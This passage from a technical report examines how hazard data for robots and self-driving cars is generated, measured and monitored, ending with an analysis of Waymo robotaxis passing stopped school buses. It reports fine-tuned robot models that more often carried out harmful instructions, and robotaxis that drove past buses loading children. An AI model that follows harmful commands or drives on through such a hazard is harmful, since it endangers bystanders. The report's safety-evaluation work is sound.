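Chang and colleagues also tested vision-language-action models, the kind that most of the robot-arm failure detectors monitor. They fine-tuned three on hazard-free demonstrations with the same kinds of objects and actions as the test. The share of dangerous runs that ended in harm rose from 19.0% to 34.6% for π0.5, from 2.0% to 13.8% for π0 and from 1.1% to 11.0% for OpenVLA. The models had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Adding safe demonstrations can thus make a robot more dangerous if none of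 them teach it when to stop.

### Staged, generated and simulated danger

Staging a hazard is fairly safe if the danger lies in how things are arranged. Choi and colleagues photographed 329 scenes in laboratories, their own homes and other settings, and paired each photo with a written action. In a typical scene, a plant sits on a windowsill directly above a power strip. Watering the plant would be dangerous, but the photographer doesn't need to water it.

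The hazard and the action also vary separately across cases. Some cases keep the power strip but have the robot move it out of the way, and others have the robot water a plant with no power strip below. A classifier that reacts to every power strip or every watering can will make mistakes on these cases, so the variations reduce the problem of incidental cues.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* mentions an evaluation in which researchers stopped testing a leading model on a real robot because the model's unsafe actions had damaged the hardware.

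Generated images are much easier to produce in large numbers. Choi and colleagues used them to train their own hazard classifier, EMBGuard. They wrote example scenarios by hand and used GPT-5.1 to expand them to about 2,400. They then varied these scenarios, made 8,700 pictures with an image generator, and combined the pictures with actions to form 15,100 training examples. GPT-5.1 also checked whether each picture showed the intended hazard.

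Generated video can also show how a danger develops, but Jindal and colleagues had to discard videos that looked unrealistic or broke the laws of physics. In December 2025, Google DeepMind tested robot policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions, inside a video-generation model. The robot can fail there without hurting anyone, but the test reveals a failure only if the video model predicts it. World models for driving that were trained on ordinary recordings tended to predict that dangerous situations would end safely, and a model of household scenes could have the same bias.

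A conventional simulator applies fixed physical rules, so it can record the results of a robot's actions. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the simulator's harm labels matched the majority view of three human annotators in 98 of 100 sampled runs. But its objects are rigid and unbreakable, and they have no temperature or contents. The researchers began with 57 candidate hazards and kept 17 after merging duplicates and removing those that the robot could not cause or the simulator could not represent. The final 17 did not include gas leaks, chemical burns or burning clothes. The simulator also could not model a reaction between the kitchen robot's bleach and ammonia.

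### Can generated hazards replace dangerous data collection?

Sinha and colleagues write that robots need data on failures and unsafe situations, but that collecting it may endanger people and robots. They say researchers have largely left the safety implications of this trade-off unexplored.

Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, reply that dangerous situations "can be generated rather than staged". They work for a company that is developing its own robot, and they offer no experiment to support this claim. Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, propose a way to generate the data but don't test it either. In their procedure, engineers list everything that needs protection, work out how each item could be harmed, and simulate thousands of variations of each scenario.

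The reply is right about hazards that a picture can show. A generated picture of medicine beside a toddler contains most of what a classifier needs to recognise the hazard, and making it puts nobody in danger. The dilemma is harder to avoid when the outcome depends on forces, materials or how people react, because the generator has to get these right and engineers need real observations to check that it does.

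Choi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether training on generated hazards helps a robot recognise real ones. They tested two sizes of the model Qwen-3-VL, with and without this training, on new generated images and on their real photographs.

| Model | Accuracy on generated images | Accuracy on real photos |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL, 2 billion parameters | 59.4% | 47.2% |
| The same after training (EMBGuard-2B) | 68.3% | 51.6% |
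| Qwen-3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 58.3% | 47.3% |
| The same after training (EMBGuard-4B) | 71.2% | 54.3% |

Training raised the larger model's accuracy by 13 percentage points on generated images but only 7 on real photos. On a smaller, balanced sample of the real photos, four people averaged 85.6%, while both trained models scored 50.5%, about what guessing would score if half of that sample was hazardous.

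The 7-point gain in accuracy could have come from fewer false alarms rather than fewer missed hazards. Reducing false alarms was one aim of the training, and it can raise accuracy even if the miss rate stays the same or gets worse. No published study appears to compare a household robot's miss rate on real hazards before and after training on generated ones.

Choi and colleagues conclude that their generated scenes capture what makes real situations risky, because models that did well on the generated images also tended to do well on the real photos. This correlation suggests that generated images can help rank models, but scores on them may still overstate accuracy on real photos. EMBGuard-4B's accuracy was 17 points higher on generated images than on real photos.

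Jindal and colleagues also greatly improved a robot-reasoning model with generated data. After training on just 200 generated images with stated limits, the model broke those limits less often than any other major model they tested. But the test images came from the same process as the training images, so the result resembles the robot-arm detector's success on hazards from the generator that produced its training data.

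Developers who generate scenes must also decide which hazards to include. Felix and Yanase argue that a few teams collect data only in settings they can foresee and reach, and that many independent contributors would cover more. The same limitation applies to people who write scenarios for an image generator. Injury records and reports from many homes can suggest hazards that a single team would overlook, and a generator can then produce many examples of each.

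The labels also have to capture what makes each situation dangerous. Odinokov and Yavorskiy illustrate their procedure with a robot that puts a can on a table in a kindergarten. The simulation labels the placement safe if the can is more than 10 cm from the edge, so that a child who bumps the table won't knock it off. If engineers used the same rule for a bottle of medicine, the training data would label the bottle safe at 12 cm, where a child could easily reach it.

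## Road-vehicle safety standards and the estimation of unrecorded hazards

Developers who generate hazards for household robots can include only the ones that somebody thinks of. Carmakers have the same problem. Their safety standards require them to reduce known hazards and to argue that unknown ones pose little risk. The standards do not specify how to measure the risk from unknown hazards. Several methods can estimate parts of it, but none can count a kind of hazard that is never recorded.

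### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise when nothing in the car has broken. For example, a camera system may work as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian, because its designers overlooked a situation or because it performs poorly in some conditions.

Engineers sort traffic scenarios by whether they are known and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) states that engineers must evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. When a test uncovers an unknown hazardous scenario, that scenario becomes known and engineers can work on it.

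A coverage gap can involve known or unknown hazards. The kitchen robot's engineers may know that mixing bleach and ammonia is dangerous and still have no recordings of it. They can deliberately fill only the gaps that involve known hazards.

According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, has no metric for how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur, but it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. The 2022 edition is still current, though a revision had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026.

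### Rules for learned components

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals mainly with machine learning and has a chapter on data. According to a summary by the engineering firm LHP, it distinguishes five kinds of dataset: training data, validation data for comparing models, test data, production data from operation, and field monitoring data collected after release. Developers have to track the versions of each dataset and link it to the system's requirements.

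Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) apply these guidelines to driving data in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*. They look for shortcomings in a dataset at every stage, from collection and annotation to maintenance, and treat them as possible causes of hazards. Developers usually judge a dataset's completeness against the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work.

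Most other robots sold in the European Union will fall under the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which applies from 20 January 2027. It requires the strictest kind of conformity assessment, involving an independent body, for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Robots with such behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. Their safety software must record data on its decisions, and this data must be kept for a year.

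It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before it goes on sale. Intertek (2025), which sells certification services, argues that it does, because the model's behaviour evolved during training. On that reading, most learned safety classifiers in machinery would need the stricter assessment.

In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amendment that requires the European Commission to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. Under those requirements, training and test data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) lists vision systems that detect humans as an example of the AI components affected.

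### Counting missing combinations

Suppose a company makes warehouse robots with a learned person detector (the figures in this example are invented). Its robots have recorded 200 hazards, each a separate occasion when somebody was in a robot's path. Reviewers tag each hazard with four conditions.

| Condition | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Posture | standing, sitting, crouching, lying |
| Lighting | bright, dim, glare |
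| Clothing | high-visibility, light, dark |
| Occlusion | fully visible, partly hidden, mostly hidden |

Every single value appears in the data, but some combinations do not. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a measure for this, borrowed from software testing:

combination coverage = combinations that appear in the data ÷ all valid combinations

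Engineers calculate it separately for combinations of two conditions, three conditions and so on.

| Conditions combined | Valid combinations | In the data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 63 | 57 | 90% |
| Three | 135 | 95 | 70% |
| All four | 108 | 40 | 37% |

Software testers concentrate on small combinations of conditions because most failures involve only a few. Small combinations also require far fewer recordings to cover. Each recording contains six pairs, and 12 well-chosen recordings would cover all 63 pairs here, whereas covering every full combination takes 108.

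The same count can be used to compare two datasets. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses the share of combinations in one dataset that are absent from another. If records from a new warehouse contain 50 of the pairs, and four of these never occur in the training data, the share is 8%. The company then knows which four pairs it needs examples of before it deploys the robot there.

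*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) gives a small example of detection errors that depend on combinations of features. A neural network had to detect a car and a pedestrian whose positions were the same in every image. It detected both when the car and the pedestrian's trousers were blue, but missed the car when the car and trousers were white. With a different type of car, still white, it detected the car but missed the pedestrian. Testing each colour and each type of car separately could have missed these errors. The example has only four images, so it does not show how common such errors are.

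Data that cover every pair of conditions can still lack combinations of three or more. The warehouse data may include people lying in dim light, people lying in dark clothing and people in dark clothing in dim light, but nobody lying in dim light in dark clothing. Counting triples would reveal this gap, but the lists of missing combinations soon get long. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), which applies a similar count to test drives, notes that it is hard to learn anything useful from a large set of missing classes. Many of these classes may also be irrelevant or impossible.

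The measure treats one example of a combination the same as a thousand and doesn't show how often the missing combinations occur. It also doesn't use the detector's results, so it can't show when the detector does well on a missing combination or badly on one in the data.

### Searching for groups with many errors

Slice discovery means searching for groups of similar examples, called slices, with an unusually high miss rate, as in the X-ray studies. Suppose the warehouse detector misses 10 of the 200 people, or 5%. The company searches the tags and finds that six of those misses are among the 12 people who were crouching and partly hidden, which gives it a specific weakness to work on.

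When a search covers many slices, some will look bad by chance. If the true miss rate is 5% everywhere, a slice with ten people has about a 1% chance of containing three or more misses, so at least one of several dozen such slices could well have that many. Six misses among 12 people would be very unlikely to occur by chance, even in a large search.

Tagging thousands of images by hand is expensive, so Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, have the image-and-text model CLIP do it. Its mistakes make weak slices look better than they are:

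observed miss rate = share of correct tags × true miss rate + share of wrong tags × miss rate of the people tagged by mistake

If the detector misses 40% of crouching people and 4% of everyone else, and 30% of the people tagged as crouching are really standing, the observed miss rate for people tagged as crouching is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 4%, or about 29%. Gannamaneni and colleagues check 60 images per tag by hand to estimate how often the tags are right, then calculate the true miss rate from the observed one. This is accurate only if the detector's errors don't depend on whether the tag is right, and their experiments show that the errors sometimes do.

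One test of the correction used an image classifier that should have recognised a person in photos of celebrities. The classifier failed on 5.6% of all the photos but on 69% of those showing women wearing hats. The estimate of that second error rate based on CLIP's tags was only 38%, and the correction raised the estimate to 61%.

They then tested published models on pedestrians in driving images, excluding those that appeared very small. One detector had an overall error rate of about 6% on the BDD100k dataset, but 22% in the worst of the top five slices. That slice contained 14% of the pedestrians and, by a rough calculation, about half of the errors. On the Cityscapes dataset, another model failed on 1.5% of pedestrians overall, but about 10% in the worst slice. The slices for these two models often involved occlusion, skin colour or clothing colour.

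As with the X-rays, the search cannot assess types missing from the test data. Here, 68 of the 108 full combinations are missing. The search also reveals little about slices with only two or three people.

In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) recommends publishing results with a statement of which slices have too few examples. Hüger also uses slices to decide which images to inspect, giving each of 1,000 driving images a risk score based on conditions such as night, small pedestrians and people near vehicles. Of the 200 highest-scoring images, 98.5% showed a "critical failure", compared with 34.0% of 200 images chosen at random.

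That difference is weak evidence of how well the scores find missed pedestrians. An image counts as a critical failure only if it contains a missed pedestrian and belongs to at least one risk slice. Only 366 of the 1,000 images belonged to any slice, so at most about 37% of a random sample could be expected to count as critical failures. The detector was also so weak that it missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random sample, and it missed a smaller share, 87.3%, in the supposedly riskier one.

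The explanation is probably that several of the slices relied on the detector's own output. If the detector found nobody in an image, the image could not be tagged as containing a small pedestrian or a crowd, so it was less likely to be selected. Hüger warns that such tags may share the detector's weaknesses. The coverage statement is more informative, because it shows that only two of the 1,000 images were tagged as night scenes. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about night driving, however the images are chosen.

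### Measuring the distance to the training data

Distance-based coverage doesn't need tags. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, or features, and the engineers calculate how far a new image's features x lie from those of each training image t:

distance = √((x₁ − t₁)² + (x₂ − t₂)² + …)

The smallest of these distances measures how unfamiliar the new image is. Suppose 95% of held-out images from the original warehouses are within a distance of 4 from their nearest training image. If 20% of the images from a new warehouse are farther away than that, instead of the expected 5%, the new site probably has conditions that the training data lack. Engineers can look at the most distant images to identify those conditions.

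Comparing every image with all the training data can be slow. For robot arms, Xu and colleagues tested a version that groups the training data into 64 clusters and measures each image's distance only to the cluster centres. But a rare hazard type may not get its own cluster, so it can look unfamiliar even though the training data include it.

Results depend on how distance is measured. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) compares several measures on data from an inspection robot. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features normally vary, identified all the unfamiliar cases at each of three thresholds, but it tended to overfit the calibration data, so it may also flag ordinary new cases. The plain distance in the formula above did poorly.

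Distance, like disagreement between the networks in a safety filter, measures unfamiliarity rather than danger. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested how well distance predicts that a person detector will miss someone. They used monitors to reject images that seemed unsafe, then measured the share of people detected in the remaining images. All the monitors used a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate on familiar images.

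| Monitor | People detected, ordinary photos | People detected, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | not compared here |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest training image | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| Monitor trained on the detector's misses | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photos, distance hardly helped. The detector probably missed people because they were small or partly hidden, not because the photo as a whole was unusual. The monitor trained on misses did much better on these photos, but its advantage nearly disappeared on drawings, tattoos, bad-weather photos and other unfamiliar images.

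Distance also depends on which details the features preserve. If the features barely change when a person lies down behind a pallet, an image of that scene will seem close to ordinary images of pallets. The maze experiment had a similar problem, because the world model's latent state did not include the block.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Combination counts show which of the listed types are missing, but not what share of all hazards they make up together. By the formula for tests without misses, a combination absent from 200 independent hazards probably makes up less than 1.5% of all hazards. But 68 combinations are absent, and together they could make up a much larger share.

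The Good-Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates that total:

chance that the next hazard is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of hazards recorded

In the warehouse, a type is a full combination of the four tags. If 14 types appear exactly once among the 200 hazards, the estimate is 14 ÷ 200, or 7%.

This works because the next hazard has almost the same chance of being a new type as the last one had. A hazard in last place would have been new if its type didn't appear among the other 199, which is true of the 14 hazards whose type appears once. If the order of the hazards carries no information, any of the 200 could equally well have come last, so the chance that the last one was new is about 14 in 200.

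The algebra gives the same answer. If type k makes up a share p_k of all hazards, then on average

types seen once ÷ n = sum over all types of p_k × (1 − p_k)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term on the right is the probability that a hazard belongs to type k and that none of the other n − 1 does. The rule therefore estimates the chance of a new type after 199 hazards instead of 200, so its estimate is slightly too high on average, by less than 0.2 percentage points in this case.

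Chance affects the estimate much more. If eight types appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 2% to 12%. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) warns that such estimates are fragile when samples are small and proposes a measure of how sensitive they are. The company should therefore report the range along with the 7% estimate.

The estimate supplies the share of hazards that belong to types absent from the data, which is needed to calculate the worst-case limit for warning systems. If the warehouse detector misses 2% of hazards of recorded types and, at worst, every hazard of a new type, the estimated 7% share of new types gives an overall miss rate of 93% × 2% + 7%, or about 9%. At the upper end of the range, where 12% of hazards are of new types, the rate is about 14%. If the assumptions hold, this is the kind of figure needed to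 argue about unknown hazards under ISO 21448.

### When the estimate goes wrong

The rule assumes that the recorded hazards are independent and come from the same source as future ones. It also depends on how the company divides hazards into types. Small changes in the records can therefore change the estimate greatly.

| Change to the records | Types seen once | Hazards counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
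| None | 14 | 200 | 7% |
| Reviewers count five video frames of each hazard separately | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Reviewers tag only posture | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| Engineers stage 20 missing combinations once each | 34 | 220 | 15% |

Counting frames separately violates the assumption that observations are independent. Every type now appears at least five times, so the estimate falls to zero even though the robots have encountered no additional hazards. In the last row, the staged examples improve the training data but raise the estimate, because staging doesn't reflect how often those hazards occur. The company should leave staged hazards out of the calculation.

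The way robots select recordings can cause a less obvious error in the estimate. If a robot saves a recording only when its detector notices a person, any type of hazard that the detector always misses never enters the records, so the estimate would leave out the hazards that matter most. To avoid this, the company needs data that doesn't depend on the detector, such as randomly chosen stretches of video or reports from warehouse staff.

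Tagging only posture gives a correct but less useful answer. The robots have already seen all four postures several times, so the next hazard is unlikely to involve a new one, but it may well involve a new combination. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) points out that merging types can only make coverage look better, so a coarse list gives a lower bound on the coverage gap.

Their experiments show that the list of types matters a great deal. They extend the rule to types with too few examples and apply it to data from wearable motion sensors. In one dataset, dividing 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity produced 78 types. A finer division put about 95% of the data in types with fewer than five examples. Grouping 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code gave about the same share.

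The agreement between the two fields is weak evidence for Pal and colleagues' claim that the method is general, because almost any dataset will give a high figure if the types are narrow enough. They also calculated these results from the observed frequencies rather than with the Good-Turing rule, so the results do not test whether the rule predicts new types correctly. In the 78-type dataset, each five-second recording overlaps the next by half, so neighbouring examples are not independent. A proper test on robots would make the estimate from early records and then count how many later hazards are of new types.

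Even a correct estimate doesn't identify the missing types or make them easy to find. If the 7% were spread evenly over the 68 missing combinations, each would make up about 0.1% of hazards. A dataset would then need about 3,000 hazards to have a 95% chance of including a given combination. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses a related calculation to find how many highway scenarios a dataset needs before it probably includes every category above a chosen frequency.

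*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if much of the danger comes from a great many rare events, it may be too expensive to find enough of them to show that the remaining risk is low.

### Conditions nobody thought to tag

The warehouse company could record all 108 combinations and still have no images of a person carrying a ladder, because none of the tags describes what people carry. Critics of coverage figures are right that full coverage of the tags is no evidence about such cases, since it shows only that the data include the listed conditions.

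Measured coverage can depend heavily on which categories are listed. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) sorts recorded traffic into ten categories, such as approaching a slower vehicle. At least one category applied about 75% of the time. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have raised this to 100% without any new recordings. The lower figure was more useful because it led the researchers to ask whether they had overlooked an important category.

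Methods that work without tags can reveal some of these omissions. Images of people with ladders may lie far from the training data or form a cluster with many misses. But someone still has to work out what the images have in common. Gannamaneni and colleagues tried three clustering methods on the celebrity photos and found it hard to tell what the images in each method's worst group had in common. One method put 64% of all the classifier's misses into a single group, which is too broad to suggest what data to collect.

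Unexplained errors can also indicate an unrecorded hazard. If the detector misses far more standing, fully visible people in good light than expected, something that the tags don't describe may be causing the misses. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) adds new conditions to a statistical model when the known ones cannot account for the failures. This method works only after the failures have appeared in the data.

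The company can also make the list less rigid by having reviewers describe each hazard in their own words before tagging it, and add a type whenever the existing tags leave out something that could matter. The first person with a ladder would then count as a type seen once and raise the Good-Turing estimate. Hüger had GPT-5.5 suggest conditions that engineers might forget, then reviewed the list by hand. Hüger had to drop one suggestion, pedestrians at crossings, because the available software could not tag it reliably, so even a condition that someone thinks of can be missing from the measured coverage.

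## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Every developer of self-driving cars knows that a stopped school bus is a hazard. Passing one with its stop arm out is illegal in all 50 US states, and other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, according to federal figures in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past such buses, even after an update that Waymo expected to solve the problem. The public record points to a faulty driving rule in some incidents and a human mistake in one, but it does not establish that missing training data caused any of them.

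### From an Atlanta video to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out on the left, and a second arm out at the front to keep children from walking too close to the bumper. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm.

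A media report of the incident prompted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to open an inquiry on 17 October. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and concluded that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

On 20 November, lawyers for the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the start of the school year, about 1.5 times a week. The letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), describes one case in which a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets during school bus hours, but Waymo declined.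 In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA whether it would pause operations, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall.

Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The recall was a formal notice of a safety defect, and the cars stayed in service because Waymo had already updated them. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in illegal passes, and the company installed the new software in stages from 5 to 17 November. Waymo knew of no collisions and attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November.

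Five of the 19 passes in Austin happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that the updates were in place. The district took this as proof that the software did not work. But the installation took until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old version. Old software cannot explain the pass on 1 December reported in CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*, or the passes that followed.

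### The December data session

In December, the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for two Waymo cars to record in a four-hour session, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo said the purpose was to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". The district's head of transportation said two or three more violations followed the session.

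FOX 7 Austin lists passes on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. WIRED covered the session in March 2026, and Briefly's *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop* reproduces part of that report, including the second half of its headline, "It Didn't Work". The passes soon after the session are weak evidence for that claim, because recordings can change a car's behaviour only after engineers have labelled them, trained or tested a model with them and installed a new release. No public document gives dates for these steps.

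Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement" since the November update. The district counted 19 passes in about 13 weeks up to 20 November and five in the next eight weeks, which is consistent with Waymo's claim. However, the later period included the winter holidays, and the counts do not show how many buses the cars encountered in either period.

### The federal query of November 2026

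On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency keeps the total confidential, and opening a query is not a finding that the update failed, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

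Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also supported further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

Most of the incidents came after the update, which shows that the problem continued, but not that the update had no effect. The fault described in the recall report affected the cars for about two months before the update was complete, and almost a year passed between then and the query. To use invented figures, if the cars had passed 20 buses in those two months and 25 in the following year, most incidents would have come after the update even though the monthly number fell from ten to about two.

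Austin's published tally cannot account for the majority, because the district had already counted 19 of its 24 passes by 20 November. So NHTSA is probably counting incidents missing from this tally, such as later passes, passes in other cities or cases from Waymo's own records.

### A stopped car and a wrong answer

The pass on 12 January 2026 is the best documented because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, published a preliminary report on it. The report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a clear morning on an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

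The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the worker answered. This may have made it look as if the bus was not loading, but the NTSB has not reported what the worker could see.

An error at any of several stages can thus cause an illegal pass. The fault described in Waymo's recall report arose at a different stage from the mistake in January.

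| Stage | Fault in the recall report | 12 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to the bus | the car stopped or began to stop | the car stopped |
| Recognising the active signals | Waymo describes no problem | the car sent a question to a remote worker |
| Remote check | Waymo mentions none | the worker wrongly answered no |
| Deciding whether to wait | the software concluded that the car was blocking a priority vehicle | the car drove on after the answer |

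The car's initial response on 12 January was safe. A dataset that recorded only the final outcome would label the event a missed hazard, and engineers might respond by collecting more pictures of buses. Better recognition could have made the car's question unnecessary, but a correct answer would also have prevented the pass, as would a rule that kept the car waiting while the arms were out. It is not public whether the car's software still detected the arms when it set off.

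### Four possible causes

The best-supported explanation for the autumn incidents is a rule that Waymo's cars should not obstruct priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could treat the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The rule was not new, but Waymo says this behaviour appeared only with its software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict other road users' actions.

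The timing fits, since most cars received the release in mid-September and Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. In this account, the car responds correctly to the bus and then misjudges the situation, so more images of flashing lights would not have helped. The prediction method may be a learned model whose training data contained too few waiting buses, but the NHTSA recall report contains no evidence of that.

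The rule cannot explain every pass. Phil Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on automated vehicles for about 30 years, objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or even slowed. He adds that a bus with its signals on is not about to move, so nobody needs to clear its path. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the rule, which leaves at least seven of Austin's 19 passes without a published explanation. The update also removed the rule's precedence over waiting for a bus, so passes after 17 November must have had another cause unless the update was faulty.

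Human error explains one of those later passes, on 12 January. In December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote workers around school buses and the criteria they or the car use to decide whether to proceed. The number of other passes that involved a remote worker is not public.

The evidence for a shortage of training examples is indirect. Waymo wanted recordings of different light patterns, and the question on 12 January suggests that the car's software could not determine whether the signals were active. But developers also collect recordings for testing, and a cautious system might send such questions to a person even when its classifier has fairly high confidence.

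Waymo's chief safety officer said in a January 2026 statement that its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (quoted in Education Week, 2026). Any coverage gap would therefore have to be narrower than school buses as a whole, such as one model of bus or one pattern of lights in low sun. Waymo could check for such a gap by comparing pass rates between bus models and lighting conditions. It could also train two models, one with the Austin recordings and one without, and test both on buses that were not at the session.

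A poor viewing angle may have contributed to the Atlanta incident, because the car approached from the right and the stop arm was on the left side of the bus. But the car stopped at first, and it later drove along the left side, where the arm was in plain view. On 12 January, the stop arms were on the side of the bus facing the Waymo, though three vehicles drove between the bus and the car. The federal documents record these positions but don't list viewing angle as a cause.

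### Misses seen from the bus

Waymo could not rely on its cars to flag these failures. If the software doesn't recognise a bus with active signals, the car's log may look like that of an uneventful drive. A warehouse robot that saves recordings only when it detects a person has the same selection problem.

Austin's school buses provided a check that didn't depend on what Waymo's cars detected. The district put cameras on all 519 buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass them illegally. The camera system automatically picks out possible violations, staff at the company BusPatrol review the clips, and the district's police decide whether to issue a citation.

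The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo paid each ticket on time, which a district police official argued showed that the company knew what its cars were doing. The official said that human drivers rarely repeat the offence, but "the Waymos were not learning". About 98% of the people cited in the first half of the school year were not cited again.

The cameras also have gaps, since their software can overlook a violation and they cover only one district. Koopman suspects that the recorded passes are a small part of the total, because many places have no cameras on their school buses. Waymo's field monitoring found the 22 September case, which the company dates as the first and which led to no citation, so each source can find incidents that the other misses.

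Engineers can use two such sources to estimate how many incidents escaped both:

estimated total = found by cameras × found by monitoring ÷ found by both

Suppose the cameras find 20 passes in a city and Waymo's monitoring finds 15, including ten of the same ones (invented figures). Monitoring therefore found half of the passes that the cameras recorded. If it also found half of the passes that the cameras missed, there were 30 in total. The two sources together found 25 different passes, so an estimated five were missed by both.

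The estimate assumes that the two sources miss incidents independently. If both tend to miss the same incidents, such as those where a truck half hides the bus, the true total is higher than the estimate. NHTSA asked Waymo how it first learned of each incident, which is part of the information the calculation needs, but the agency would also have to know all the incidents that each source found.

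### Why nobody outside can compute a miss rate

Counting passes gives only the top half of the fraction:

rate of illegal passes = illegal passes ÷ stopped buses with active signals that the cars met

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). That count is close to the denominator needed to calculate how often the vehicles pass the stopped buses they encounter. Without it, Austin's average of 1.5 passes a week is compatible with very different rates.

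| Stopped buses met in Austin each week (assumed) | Rate of illegal passes |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.03% |

The "thousands" of weekly encounters in Waymo's statement cannot be used to calculate the rate of passes in Austin. The figure covers the whole country, and the statement does not distinguish buses stopped with their signals on from moving buses. Dividing Austin's passes by a national number of encounters would make the rate look far too low, because it would leave out passes in other cities.

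Comparisons with human drivers also don't account for how often each vehicle meets a stopped school bus. Koopman divides the 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 Waymo cars in Austin and gets 12%, against roughly 1% for the area's human drivers. But a robotaxi drives for much of the day, while a private car is parked most of the time. If each robotaxi met 12 times as many stopped buses as a private car, the violation rates per encounter would be about the same. The comparison does show that violations were frequent for such a small fleet.

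Even the correct rate of illegal passes would not measure the classifier's miss rate. To calculate the miss rate, Waymo would have to separate the passes in which the software failed to recognise the signals from those in which it recognised them but the car drove on anyway. It would also have to include signals the software missed while the car was stopped for another reason, such as traffic ahead.

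### How many clean encounters would be enough

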